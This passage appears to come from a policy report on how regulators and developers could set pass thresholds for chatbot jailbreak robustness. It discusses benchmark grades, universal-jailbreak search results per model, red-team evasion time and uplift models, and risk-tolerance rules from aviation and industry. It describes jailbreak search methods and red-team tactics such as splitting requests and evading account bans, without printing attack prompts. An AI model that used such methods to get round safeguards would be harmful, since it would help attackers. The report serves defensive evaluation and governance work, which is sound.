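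Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how the draft works. They sent 1,200 requests covering 12 kinds of hazard to each of 39 text models. They then applied every attack method in the benchmark to every request and sent the results to the same models. A single automated judge labelled all the answers as violating or not. The main result is the drop between the two rounds:

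Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

In MLCommons's example, a model that answers safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a Resilience Gap of 20 percentage points. The average gap was 19.8 points for the 39 text models. It was 25.3 points for five models that accept pictures as well as text, which were tested with a separate set of requests.

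MLCommons reports that all 39 text models scored worse under attack than without it. Thirty-five dropped at least one grade, including six that dropped two, and none earned a grade above "Good" under attack.

Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard before release. This limit is useful only alongside a limit on the failure rate under attack, because a less safe model can have a smaller gap. A model that gives violating answers to 50% of hazardous requests normally and 55% under attack has a gap of 5 points, while one that goes from 1% to 15% has a gap of 14, even though the second model is far safer in both conditions.

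The jailbreak grade sets such a limit, but a loose one. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results page puts the boundaries between the lower four grades at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% violating responses, which implies a rate of about 15.4% for the reference system. A model can therefore earn "Good" while giving violating answers to more than a fifth of the attack prompts.

The choice of reference explains much of this. Goel and colleagues took it from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and wanted one that performed well but was small enough to run easily, so that other laboratories could reproduce the grading. But they tested only open-weight models, so they claimed that "Good" marks a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot without comparing it with the strongest commercial safeguards.

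The automated judge also makes mistakes. In a check of 921 items, it accepted 17.1% of violating answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If it flagged safe answers of every kind that often, a model that never violated the rules would appear to violate them about 30% of the time and be graded "Fair". The judge must do better on some answers, because three models earned "Very Good" in the round without attacks. Even so, MLCommons describes the error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

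Goel and colleagues also state that the grade does not assess risk. They note that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so someone could argue that any number of violating answers above zero carries nearly the same risk. That argument is too strong for insults or spam, but it is a fair warning against approving a model for dangerous uses just because it is graded "Good".

### A floor made from defences already in use

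The research nonprofit FAR.AI bases its threshold on what several developers already do, rather than on one reference system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) presents version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026. Under the standard, developers should protect their models against a defined set of readily accessible jailbreaks. They can do this with defences that competitors have described publicly and already use in their products. A model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

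They argue for a floor on the grounds that someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever capable model complies. Making the most robust model even more robust therefore does little for public safety while a less robust model of similar ability remains available. This is a good reason to hold every developer to a minimum, but it doesn't establish how high the minimum should be.

The test looks for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues elsewhere give the cutoff as "at least 75%". With 72 requests per domain, the first wording requires 55 successes and the second requires 54, so a legal threshold would have to specify which applies. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are technical questions that outside experts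 reviewed, and the other half are plainly harmful.

The team combined 67 known building blocks into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. To avoid the expense of running every candidate on all 360 requests, the team screened them in rounds. It tried each candidate on 8 requests in a domain, then on 24 new ones if the candidate worked on at least half, and then on the full set of 72 if it worked on at least half of those 24.

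| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; lower bound about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; lower bound about $14,000 |

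The two rows of zeros are good evidence that the floor is attainable. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also showed no universal jailbreaks. However, according to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards appear to reflect more than a year of work on layered defences, so a developer starting now would need time to catch up. Newer models also do not always do better. Grok 4.5 showed none of the ten biological jailbreaks that expert guidance had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

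#### The lower bound when nothing works

For Grok and Gemini, the average cost is the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. When none are found, this average is undefined, so Timm and colleagues use the "rule of three". If n independent candidates all fail, the true share of working candidates is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996.

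After 1,000 failures, for example, at most about 3 candidates in 1,000 work. An attacker who draws candidates from the same pool should expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. Multiplying that number by the average cost of testing a candidate gives a lower bound on the attacker's expected cost in dollars. The published calculation also adjusts for near-duplicate candidates.

The lower bound depends heavily on how much testing the team did. If the team had tried twice as many candidates and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled with no change to the model. In the detailed estimates, the same bound of $14,200 applies to Claude Fable 5 in every domain and to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search also found nothing. The bound is therefore little help in judging which of these models is stronger. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker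 would pay less.

The bound covers only attackers who search this pool of candidates. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's behaviour because they cost too much to run at this scale, but they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. The omission matters because a model can meet the Minimal Standard and still be jailbroken by a patient expert, and the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

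#### Using dollars as a pass mark

The dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than for setting a threshold. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median cost across the five domains is $393 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply before testing them in full, and about $3,300 if the attacker tests every candidate in full. Gemini would therefore fail a $1,000 threshold under the first assumption and pass it under the second. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

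The ranking of domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, which makes cyber the model's weakest domain. In the estimate for the thrifty attacker, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, more than in any other domain where random search found a universal jailbreak for the model. A developer deciding where to strengthen its safeguards could reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

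Errors by the automated graders also tend to favour the developers. Compared with human labels, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology they missed 33%. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% line. The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, since the team found the ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. But finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4% of real successes.

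### Adding the provider's own claim

A floor does not stop a strong system from getting worse until it reaches the floor. The formula in *Governance-as-Code* addresses this by also holding each provider to its own documentation. Paul and Nandy define the required pass rate, the share of attacks a system must withstand, as

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_floor is a minimum for the type of use, taken from a published benchmark or, once one is available, a harmonised standard. τ_baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop the provider has declared tolerable.

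Suppose the floor is 90%, the provider claimed that its system withstands 97% of attacks, and the tolerated drop is 2 percentage points. The system must then withstand 95% of attacks. If the provider had claimed only 91%, subtracting 2 points would give 89%, so the 90% floor would apply.

This gives providers a reason to claim less. If two companies sold equally robust products, the one that documented its full result would face the stricter test. A large δ also makes the test easier to pass, just as a modest claim does. A regulator could reduce the problem by taking the baseline from an independent test and capping δ, but then the formula would no longer rely on the provider's own claim.

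Paul and Nandy mention HELM, a broad benchmark of language models that covers much more than resistance to attack, as a possible source for the floor. They admit that the floor and the tolerated drop currently rest on expert judgement, but argue that an assessor can challenge each value because the software records it with its source. This is a real improvement over an unexplained number in a script, although the values are still guesses.

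In one trial, Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks on a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. The attacks extracted its hidden instructions 23% of the time and obtained prohibited advice 8% of the time. They report that both results failed the threshold but don't give its value.

Their other trial shows why a single pass rate can mislead. A content generator's safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but deceptive. The overall pass rate would be about 83% on a test with equal numbers of both, but about 98% on one with 19 overt cases for every deceptive one. Paul and Nandy call for results by class of attack, and each class should have its own threshold. Otherwise a provider can pass by filling the test with attacks that its system handles well.

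### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also uses comparisons between models, but to decide how much assessment a model needs. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a given systemic risk. The developer can then skip some work on that risk, including the independent external evaluation that the Code normally requires.

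To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios from the reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight, up-to-date benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference in the new model's design, abilities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

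The reference model must also either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with its developer finding the risks acceptable. The company making the comparison must know enough about how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Companies will mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones, because they seldom know enough about a competitor's.

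A lower score counts in a model's favour here because the benchmarks mainly measure dangerous abilities. Two models could contain the same knowledge about viruses but differ greatly in how easily a jailbreak extracts it. The Code addresses this with its condition on known differences in safeguards, but a developer that hasn't run the same attacks on both models may not know of any differences.

A developer applying the rule properly would therefore attack both models in the same way, with enough attempts to detect a difference that matters. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts succeed against the reference model and 6 of 100 against the new one. Chance could easily produce that result, but the true success rate might also have tripled, so finding no significant difference in a small test is not enough. The developer should decide in advance how much worse the new model may be, and then show at a stated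 confidence level that the difference is smaller than that.

The rule resembles requirements elsewhere that a new system be at least as safe as existing ones. Any weakness in the reference model therefore carries over to the new one. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having passed the Code's full assessment. The condition about unacceptable risks offers some protection, but it depends on the developer noticing grounds for concern about a model it may have built itself.

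### What a good result is worth

The main practical advantage of a performance-based threshold is that a provider can't dismiss it as impossible. If two competitors already meet the Minimal Standard, a third has to explain why it doesn't. Outsiders can also check the result by running the same test, without needing the provider's estimates of how many attackers there are or what they might do. Environmental regulators have based emission limits on the best-performing plants for similar reasons.

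This makes the method well suited to buying decisions. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the Minimal Standard a condition of public procurement. A ministry choosing between four chatbots could use a common test to see which are easiest to break. If the products are otherwise similar, it can choose the most robust one without a precise estimate of harm.

Approving a system differs from choosing the best one, because the responsible body can reject every candidate. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's November contest, at 0.3%, but a million attempts at that rate would still produce about 3,000 successes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each success gives the attacker, which the contest ranking doesn't measure.

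Even the best systems in a field can also be too weak to use safely. Mądry and colleagues' best-known CIFAR-10 classifier was an important advance in 2017, but it mislabelled more than half of the pictures under the hardest attack. If a regulator had set the pass mark for road-sign cameras at the equivalent level, a classifier that passed would have been strong for its time but still unsafe to use in a car.

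## Deriving the threshold from a level of acceptable risk

Deriving a risk-based threshold takes five steps:

1. Name the harm and who would suffer it.
2. Fix how much of it is tolerable over a stated period, such as one death in 100 years or $1 million a year.
3. Model the path from attack to harm: how many people attack, how often they succeed, and how often a success leads to harm.
4. Share the tolerable amount among all the causes that could produce the same harm.
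5. Solve for the highest attack success rate that keeps the system within its share.

The earlier chatbot example, with its limit of one injury in ten years, did not divide that limit among the possible sources of injury. This division matters whenever several systems, or several kinds of attack on one system, can cause the same injury.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known threshold of this kind. A system failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, may happen at most about once per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. All system failures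 together could therefore cause at most one severe accident per 10 million hours.

Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft at once. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from an association of European regulators, calls the assumption of 100 failures arbitrary. It says the regulators based the tolerable amount on the record of existing aircraft, because they thought it reasonable that new designs should cause serious accidents no more often. The most famous risk-based threshold therefore also rests on past performance, although the regulators looked at how often people died rather than how well aircraft did in a test.

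A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no manufacturer can test for the limit directly. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and combine the rates. If each of two independent backups has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

### Why the derivation doesn't cover an opponent

This approach works for faults that arise by chance. The FAA restricts its numbers to "statistically controllable" hazards. Its definition of external events includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

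The first difficulty is estimating how often attacks will occur, because a low rate in the past predicts little. Worn bolts fail about as often from one year to the next, whatever anyone knows about them, but attacks on a chatbot can multiply within a day of someone publishing a working jailbreak.

Multiplying the rates also fails, because an attacker can search for a wording that every filter misses, such as a request in a rare language, and then use it every time. If three filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, only one request in a million would get past all three, but only if their misses were independent. Even without attackers, the FAA tells engineers to check whether failures are independent, because a fire or a maintenance error can disable several systems together.

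Sharing the risk equally among failures also stops making sense for jailbreaks. Fixing 99 of 100 equally likely aircraft faults removes 99% of the risk, but fixing 99 of 100 known jailbreaks may remove hardly any, because attackers can all switch to the last one.

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with software. The JAA says its method does not directly apply to software, because nobody can assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing. The JAA instead relies on controls over how companies write and check the code. A jailbreak is more like a software error than a worn bolt, because the flaw is present from release and the right input triggers it.

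Some of aviation's other rules transfer better to adversarial robustness than its one-in-a-billion figure. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA adds that meeting the figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. By the same reasoning, a low calculated rate wouldn't excuse a developer for leaving a known jailbreak open.

The FAA's August 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, limits catastrophes caused by two failures when one may have gone unnoticed for more than one flight. In the FAA's worked example, engineers assume the hidden failure has already happened. The combined rate of the remaining failures that could then bring the aircraft down must be around one per 100,000 flight hours or less. A chatbot developer could likewise assume attackers have already beaten the input filter, and set a separate, looser limit on failures of the remaining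 safeguards.

### Rules for deciding what is tolerable

Many organisations record how much risk they will tolerate in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity coloured green, yellow and red. Van Veen (2014) identifies the matrix's weakness in *Is it safe enough?*, a paper on railway safety: its users choose the values along its sides themselves. A matrix shows a decision about tolerable risk without giving a reason for it. Safety regulators have developed several rules that can justify such a decision.

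#### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule is to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written by the Health and Safety Executive for major chemical sites, describes three regions of risk. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator may refuse a further measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

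HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit on the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the publication as widely used in industry. An easy mistake is to allot the whole of such a limit to a single hazard when a worker faces dozens.

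Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a pass threshold sets only the upper limit on risk. Suppose a chatbot's expected harm is $800,000 a year and the limit is $1 million. If a new filter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $300,000 of harm, the developer must still install it. The developer would not have to install a filter that costs $5 million and prevents $50,000 of harm.

#### At least as safe as what exists

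French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, French for "overall at least as good", which French law calls GAME. According to STRMTG, the state's safety service for trams, metros and cable cars, a decree of May 2003 made the rule binding on new urban guided transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) applies it to automated road transport, including driverless shuttles.

Comparing a system's overall safety with its predecessor's means nobody has to defend an absolute number of deaths. But a driverless shuttle could pass this comparison because it has fewer ordinary accidents than a human driver, even if an altered road sign fools it far more easily. Anyone concerned with attacks in particular needs a separate comparison for them. A chatbot also has no obvious predecessor. Its developer could compare it with a search engine, last year's model or a knowledgeable friend, and get three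 different thresholds.

#### Fixed limits on individual risk

A third approach caps the risk a system may add to any one person's life. Global Railway Review describes the version used on railways, "minimum endogenous mortality". It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year for older children and young teenagers. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. This assumes each person is exposed to about 20 such systems.

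Limits of this kind suit a system whose failures hurt identifiable users one at a time, but they work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a jailbroken model enabled an attack that killed 1,000 people once a century in a country of 70 million. Each resident's added risk would be about 1 in 7 million a year, well within HSE's broadly acceptable region. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The hypothetical attack would be 50 times more frequent than that limit.

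HSE set its figure for industrial sites, and a legislature might reasonably choose a different one for AI, but HSE's figure is an example of the frequency limit that California's SB 53 lacks.

#### Total harm or added harm

The responsible body must also decide whether to limit total harm or only the harm a new system adds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes both approaches among its members, which are leading AI developers. A fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023, gives a stable standard but can penalise a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids this but permits what the forum calls "risk creep". If each of 20 models is allowed to add $1 million a year of expected harm, all 20 can pass while together adding $20 million a year.

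Aviation and the railway limit both avoid this by setting the total acceptable risk first and then dividing it. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI models, and it would require an authority that could set each competing developer's share.

### Who has the standing to decide

Expertise in estimating risk does not give someone the authority to decide how much of it to accept on other people's behalf. A company that pays for every fraud its face scanner lets through can set its own tolerance. A developer whose model might help someone make a weapon is in a different position, because it earns the revenue from the release while other people bear the harm.

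The Frontier Model Forum largely accepts this. It says that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that the final decision on acceptable risk requires public discussion and suitable governance. For now, its members set their own limits, and critics accuse some of loosening them.

British nuclear regulation offers a precedent for defining acceptable risk. In 1988, after the Layfield report on nuclear power, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its first document on tolerable risk. It explained how operators controlled nuclear risks and compared those risks with others, on the principle that the public ought to have an accurate account. HSE later extended the framework to other industries, after a consultation that drew over 150 responses. In *Managing risks to the public*, the UK government tells officials to use cost-benefit analysis to estimate how much society wants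 to spend on reducing a risk, and to take explicit steps to find out what people are concerned about and why.

A public body should set the tolerable level of harm, independent experts should estimate how attacks lead to harm, and the developer should show that its system meets the resulting threshold. If no public body has set a level, the developer can at least start from a published criterion, such as HSE's, written by someone with no stake in the release.

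### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the procedure for a chatbot. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write this one. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute's motive was to learn which measures of safeguards to use and what thresholds on them correspond to a given level of risk.

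The imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount, T, of expected large-scale harm. It first has to express a category such as "low risk" as a number, for instance expected deaths or dollars of damage a year. The paper leaves the value of T to the developer.

The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 each, and an attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must also argue that helping such people, by one specified route, is the only way the assistant could push risk above T. If the assistant could also help trained specialists, the case as written would fail.

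#### The safeguard evaluation

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route from start to finish. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. They may reword requests, split them up and take them in any order. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.

Each person's result is a curve showing how many requests they have had fulfilled after a given time spent on evasion. This is more informative than the time to a first jailbreak because it shows whether one trick works for every request or the person has to find a new one each time.

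Account bans would make the measurements erratic, so the developer tests them separately. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the testers add a time penalty instead of closing the account. A second team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Finally, the developer combines the individual curves and extrapolates them.

The derivation depends on the red team being at least as able and motivated as the real attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore want its members to hold no shares in the company, earn bonuses for success, and have access to whatever novices could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

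#### The uplift model

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a system gives someone beyond the tools they already have. The model calculates yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Experts estimate the first three and also p(t) for a world without the assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities supply p(t) for an assistant with no safeguards.

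The safeguard evaluation then shifts that last curve to the right. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. At five requests a day, 150 requests to an unprotected assistant take 30 days. If evasion adds 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days instead, and fewer people will keep trying that long.

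The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second quantity contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently a misprint.)

Clymer and colleagues leave the number of attempts and the damage to an interactive website, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the model yields a threshold. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, half of those still trying give up every 30 days, 5% of those who finish the work succeed, and each success does $100 million of damage.

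| Situation | Days needed | Share who last that long | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 1 in 64 | $7.8 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 1 in 2 | $250 million |
| Safeguards that take 90 days to evade | 120 | 1 in 16 | $31.3 million |

The safeguards prevent most of the damage, but the assistant still adds about $23 million in damage a year. If T is $10 million, total damage may be at most $17.8 million, so no more than 3.6% of attackers may last long enough to finish. The share falls to 3.6% at 144 days, of which 30 are ordinary work. The pass threshold is therefore about 114 days of evasion for the whole set of requests.

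Once evasion takes 150 days, the assistant saves no time, so a rational attacker would not use it. Beyond that point the formula gives negative uplift, which the developer should treat as zero.

If an attacker can find a universal jailbreak in about seven hours, as an expert did in the slower of the UK AI Security Institute's two tests, E(r) stays near seven hours no matter how many requests follow. Expected damage would then be about $248 million, almost the same as with no safeguards. The novices in the model would take longer than an expert to find such a jailbreak, unless someone published it.

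#### What the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. Two of the assumptions matter especially for attackers. One is that attempts are independent, but a single shared jailbreak can help all the attackers at once. The other is that the number of attempts a year is fixed, but an assistant that makes success more likely may lead more people to try.

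The method also suits only slow harms. In the paper's example simulation, risk takes three months to pass T after a universal jailbreak appears, and the developer allows itself one month to respond, so it can act in time. Someone who needed only two answers and an afternoon to cause harm would finish before anyone noticed. The paper leaves such cases as an open problem.

### A worked threshold: $1 million a year

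A simpler model is enough when the measure is an attack success rate. Suppose a responsible body makes these invented estimates for one chatbot:

- 1,000 serious attackers a year try to get past the safeguards.
- 1% of successful bypasses lead to harm.
- Each harm costs $10 million.
- The tolerable loss is $1 million a year.

Let q be the share of attackers who succeed, counting one bypass for each. The expected yearly loss is

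1,000 × q × 0.01 × $10 million = q × $100 million

To keep this within $1 million, q can be at most 1%. About ten attackers would then succeed each year, and on average one of them would cause harm every ten years.

If each attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the limit per attempt is

1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.02%

or about 1 in 5,000. Because real attempts are rarely independent, a tester who can measure success within 50 attempts directly should use the 1% limit instead.

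This example allots the full $1 million to one chatbot. If four similar chatbots shared it equally, each would get $250,000, and the limit for each would be 0.25% of attackers succeeding. The example also assumes that none of the harm would have happened without the chatbot. If half of it would have happened anyway and the body cares only about added harm, the limit for the single chatbot doubles from 1% to 2%.

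A $10 million loss every decade and a $10 billion disaster every 10,000 years both average $1 million a year, but few people would regard them as equivalent. For severe harms, the body therefore needs a second limit on the chance of a very large event, like HSE's criterion for 50 deaths.

#### The input that matters most

The expected loss is the product of its inputs, so doubling the number of attackers, the share of bypasses that cause harm or the loss from each harm halves the permitted success rate. Because equal proportional changes in these inputs have equal effects, the least certain input adds the most uncertainty to the threshold.

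| Input | Plausible range | Limit on attackers who succeed | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bypasses that cause harm | 0.1% to 10% | 10% to 0.1% | 0.21% to 0.002% |
| Serious attackers a year | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3% to 0.33% | 0.07% to 0.007% |
| Cost of each harm | $3 million to $30 million | 3.3% to 0.33% | 0.07% to 0.007% |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 to 200 | 1% throughout | 0.05% to 0.005% |

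The ranges and the estimates are both invented, but the order of the ranges, from narrowest to widest, is realistic. A developer can count suspicious accounts, and an insurer can put a price on many kinds of damage. Far fewer people know what happens after a bypass, when the attacker still has to understand the answer, obtain materials and avoid arrest. In this example, uncertainty about the share of bypasses that lead to harm is enough to change the threshold by a factor of 100.

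If all three estimates in the loss formula made the limit too lenient, it should have been about 0.01% of attackers. If all three made it too strict, the expected loss stays under $1 million even when every attacker succeeds, so the chatbot needs no safeguards against this harm.

Errors that extreme are unlikely to coincide. If the errors are independent, the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared ranges, measured in powers of ten. The range is one power of ten either way for the share that causes harm and half a power for each of the other two, so the combined range is √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 17 either way. The limit on successful attackers then lies between 0.06% and 17%.

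The body can also use this to decide which research to fund. Learning the exact number of attackers would reduce the factor from 17 to 13, while narrowing the estimate of the share that causes harm to within a factor of three would reduce it to about 7.

### Is the precision false?

Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks measured. They are right about how people report results. Reporting "0.0201% per attempt" from the estimates above without a range would mislead the reader. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that numerical risk estimates for AI often come from experts, whereas nuclear engineers can often use records of component failures.

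Even with good records, estimates of a probability can differ widely. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities gives two figures for the chance that a flight meets conditions resulting in a stall: 1 in 100,000 and, from a later study, 1 in 20 million.

The objection is weaker as a reason to avoid modelling, because a threshold chosen without a model still implies an amount of harm. Suppose a developer adopts a limit of 2% per attempt because it sounds strict. Over 50 independent attempts, about 64% of attackers would succeed, and the expected loss in the example would be $64 million a year. Even if the estimates overstated the harm by the full factor of 17, the loss would be nearly $4 million, well above the tolerable amount. A developer can therefore use even a model this rough to rule out a 2% limit, though not to choose between 0.02% and 0.03%.

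Rough models are also useful for comparing safeguards. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) attacked a small language model connected to 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. They estimated losses by combining the attack success rates with published data breach costs in 10,000 simulated runs for each case. The unprotected system had an expected loss of $313,000 per attack scenario. Blocking access to the sensitive records cut this by about 94%, while a rule-based filter on the model's answers hardly helped.

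For every dollar spent, the access block prevented $9.83 of expected loss, automatic removal of names and numbers prevented $5.97, and the filter prevented $0.05. The filter would still rank last if its figure were 100 times higher. The order of the top two is fragile, because Moulton and colleagues assumed that every safeguard cost $30,000. If the access block cost two-thirds more than the removal tool, it would rank second.

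In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter accepts numerical estimates but guesses that experts would do better if asked directly for the total yearly risk from a model than if asked about each stage of an attack. That may be true, since errors in the steps can compound and analysts can leave out whole routes to harm. But a single total has no term for robustness, so nobody can derive a pass threshold from it. The direct estimate is more useful as a check. If experts put the total at $50 million a year and the step-by-step calculation gives $1 million, analysts should find out why before using either number.

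Surveys can combine the two approaches. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, splits risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It also reports estimates by cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters of the damage if AI gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers the ability to write elite exploits. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Even the low end of this wide range is far above any tolerance measured in millions, so the estimate is still informative.

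Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit began with an arbitrary assumption too. The FAA says it has kept the number since Concorde because decades of service have shown that the safety achieved with it, alongside the fail-safe rules, is acceptable. Experience can also correct a poor estimate of how often a chatbot helps with small frauds, because the frauds keep happening and investigators can count them. It can't do this for a weapon that might kill thousands, because the first clear evidence of an error could be the disaster itself. For harms of that size, the body has to set the threshold from the cautious end of its range and accept that it may hold back a system that is safe enough.

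## A working example: pass marks for fingerprint and face recognition

Fingerprint and face recognition systems have had published pass thresholds for adversarial robustness since 2018. In these tests, the attacker holds a fake finger, a photograph or a mask up to the sensor, which the industry calls a presentation attack. Two of the best-known sets of thresholds come from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, and Google, which sets the requirements for Android-compatible phones.

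Fake fingerprints and faces get through far more often than strangers using their own finger or face. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) allows a device at the highest level to accept up to 1 in 10,000 strangers and up to 7% of fakes, a rate 700 times as high.

### What the test standard measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect presentation attacks. It sorts fakes into "species". Fakes in the same species are made the same way and differ only in whose finger or face they copy. For example, gelatin fingers made to one recipe are one species, and wood-glue fingers are another.

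The measure that matters most for a pass mark is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR:

IAPAR = presentations of one kind of fake that the system accepts ÷ all presentations of that kind

The whole-system error rate counts a fake as a success only if it both passes for a living person and matches the victim. The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of fakes that the detector alone mistakes for real. A gelatin finger too smudged to match anyone could therefore raise the APCER without raising the whole-system rate, so a 1% limit on one is not equivalent to a 1% limit on the other.

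ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes a test method but doesn't set a pass mark. Its conformance clause, as shown on the Czech standards portal nlfnorm.cz, covers how testers plan, carry out and report an evaluation. A product could accept half of all fakes in a test that fully conformed to the standard, so a buyer who sees "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" still needs to ask for the result.

Laboratories and certification schemes add their own limits. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes one of the laboratory's tests, in which no more than 1% of fakes may succeed. The test uses five kinds of fake, such as silicone, latex or resin masks, with up to $300 of materials for each kind. In the version that tests the whole system, testers make 300 presentations, so the system fails if more than three succeed.

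### FIDO limits every kind of fake

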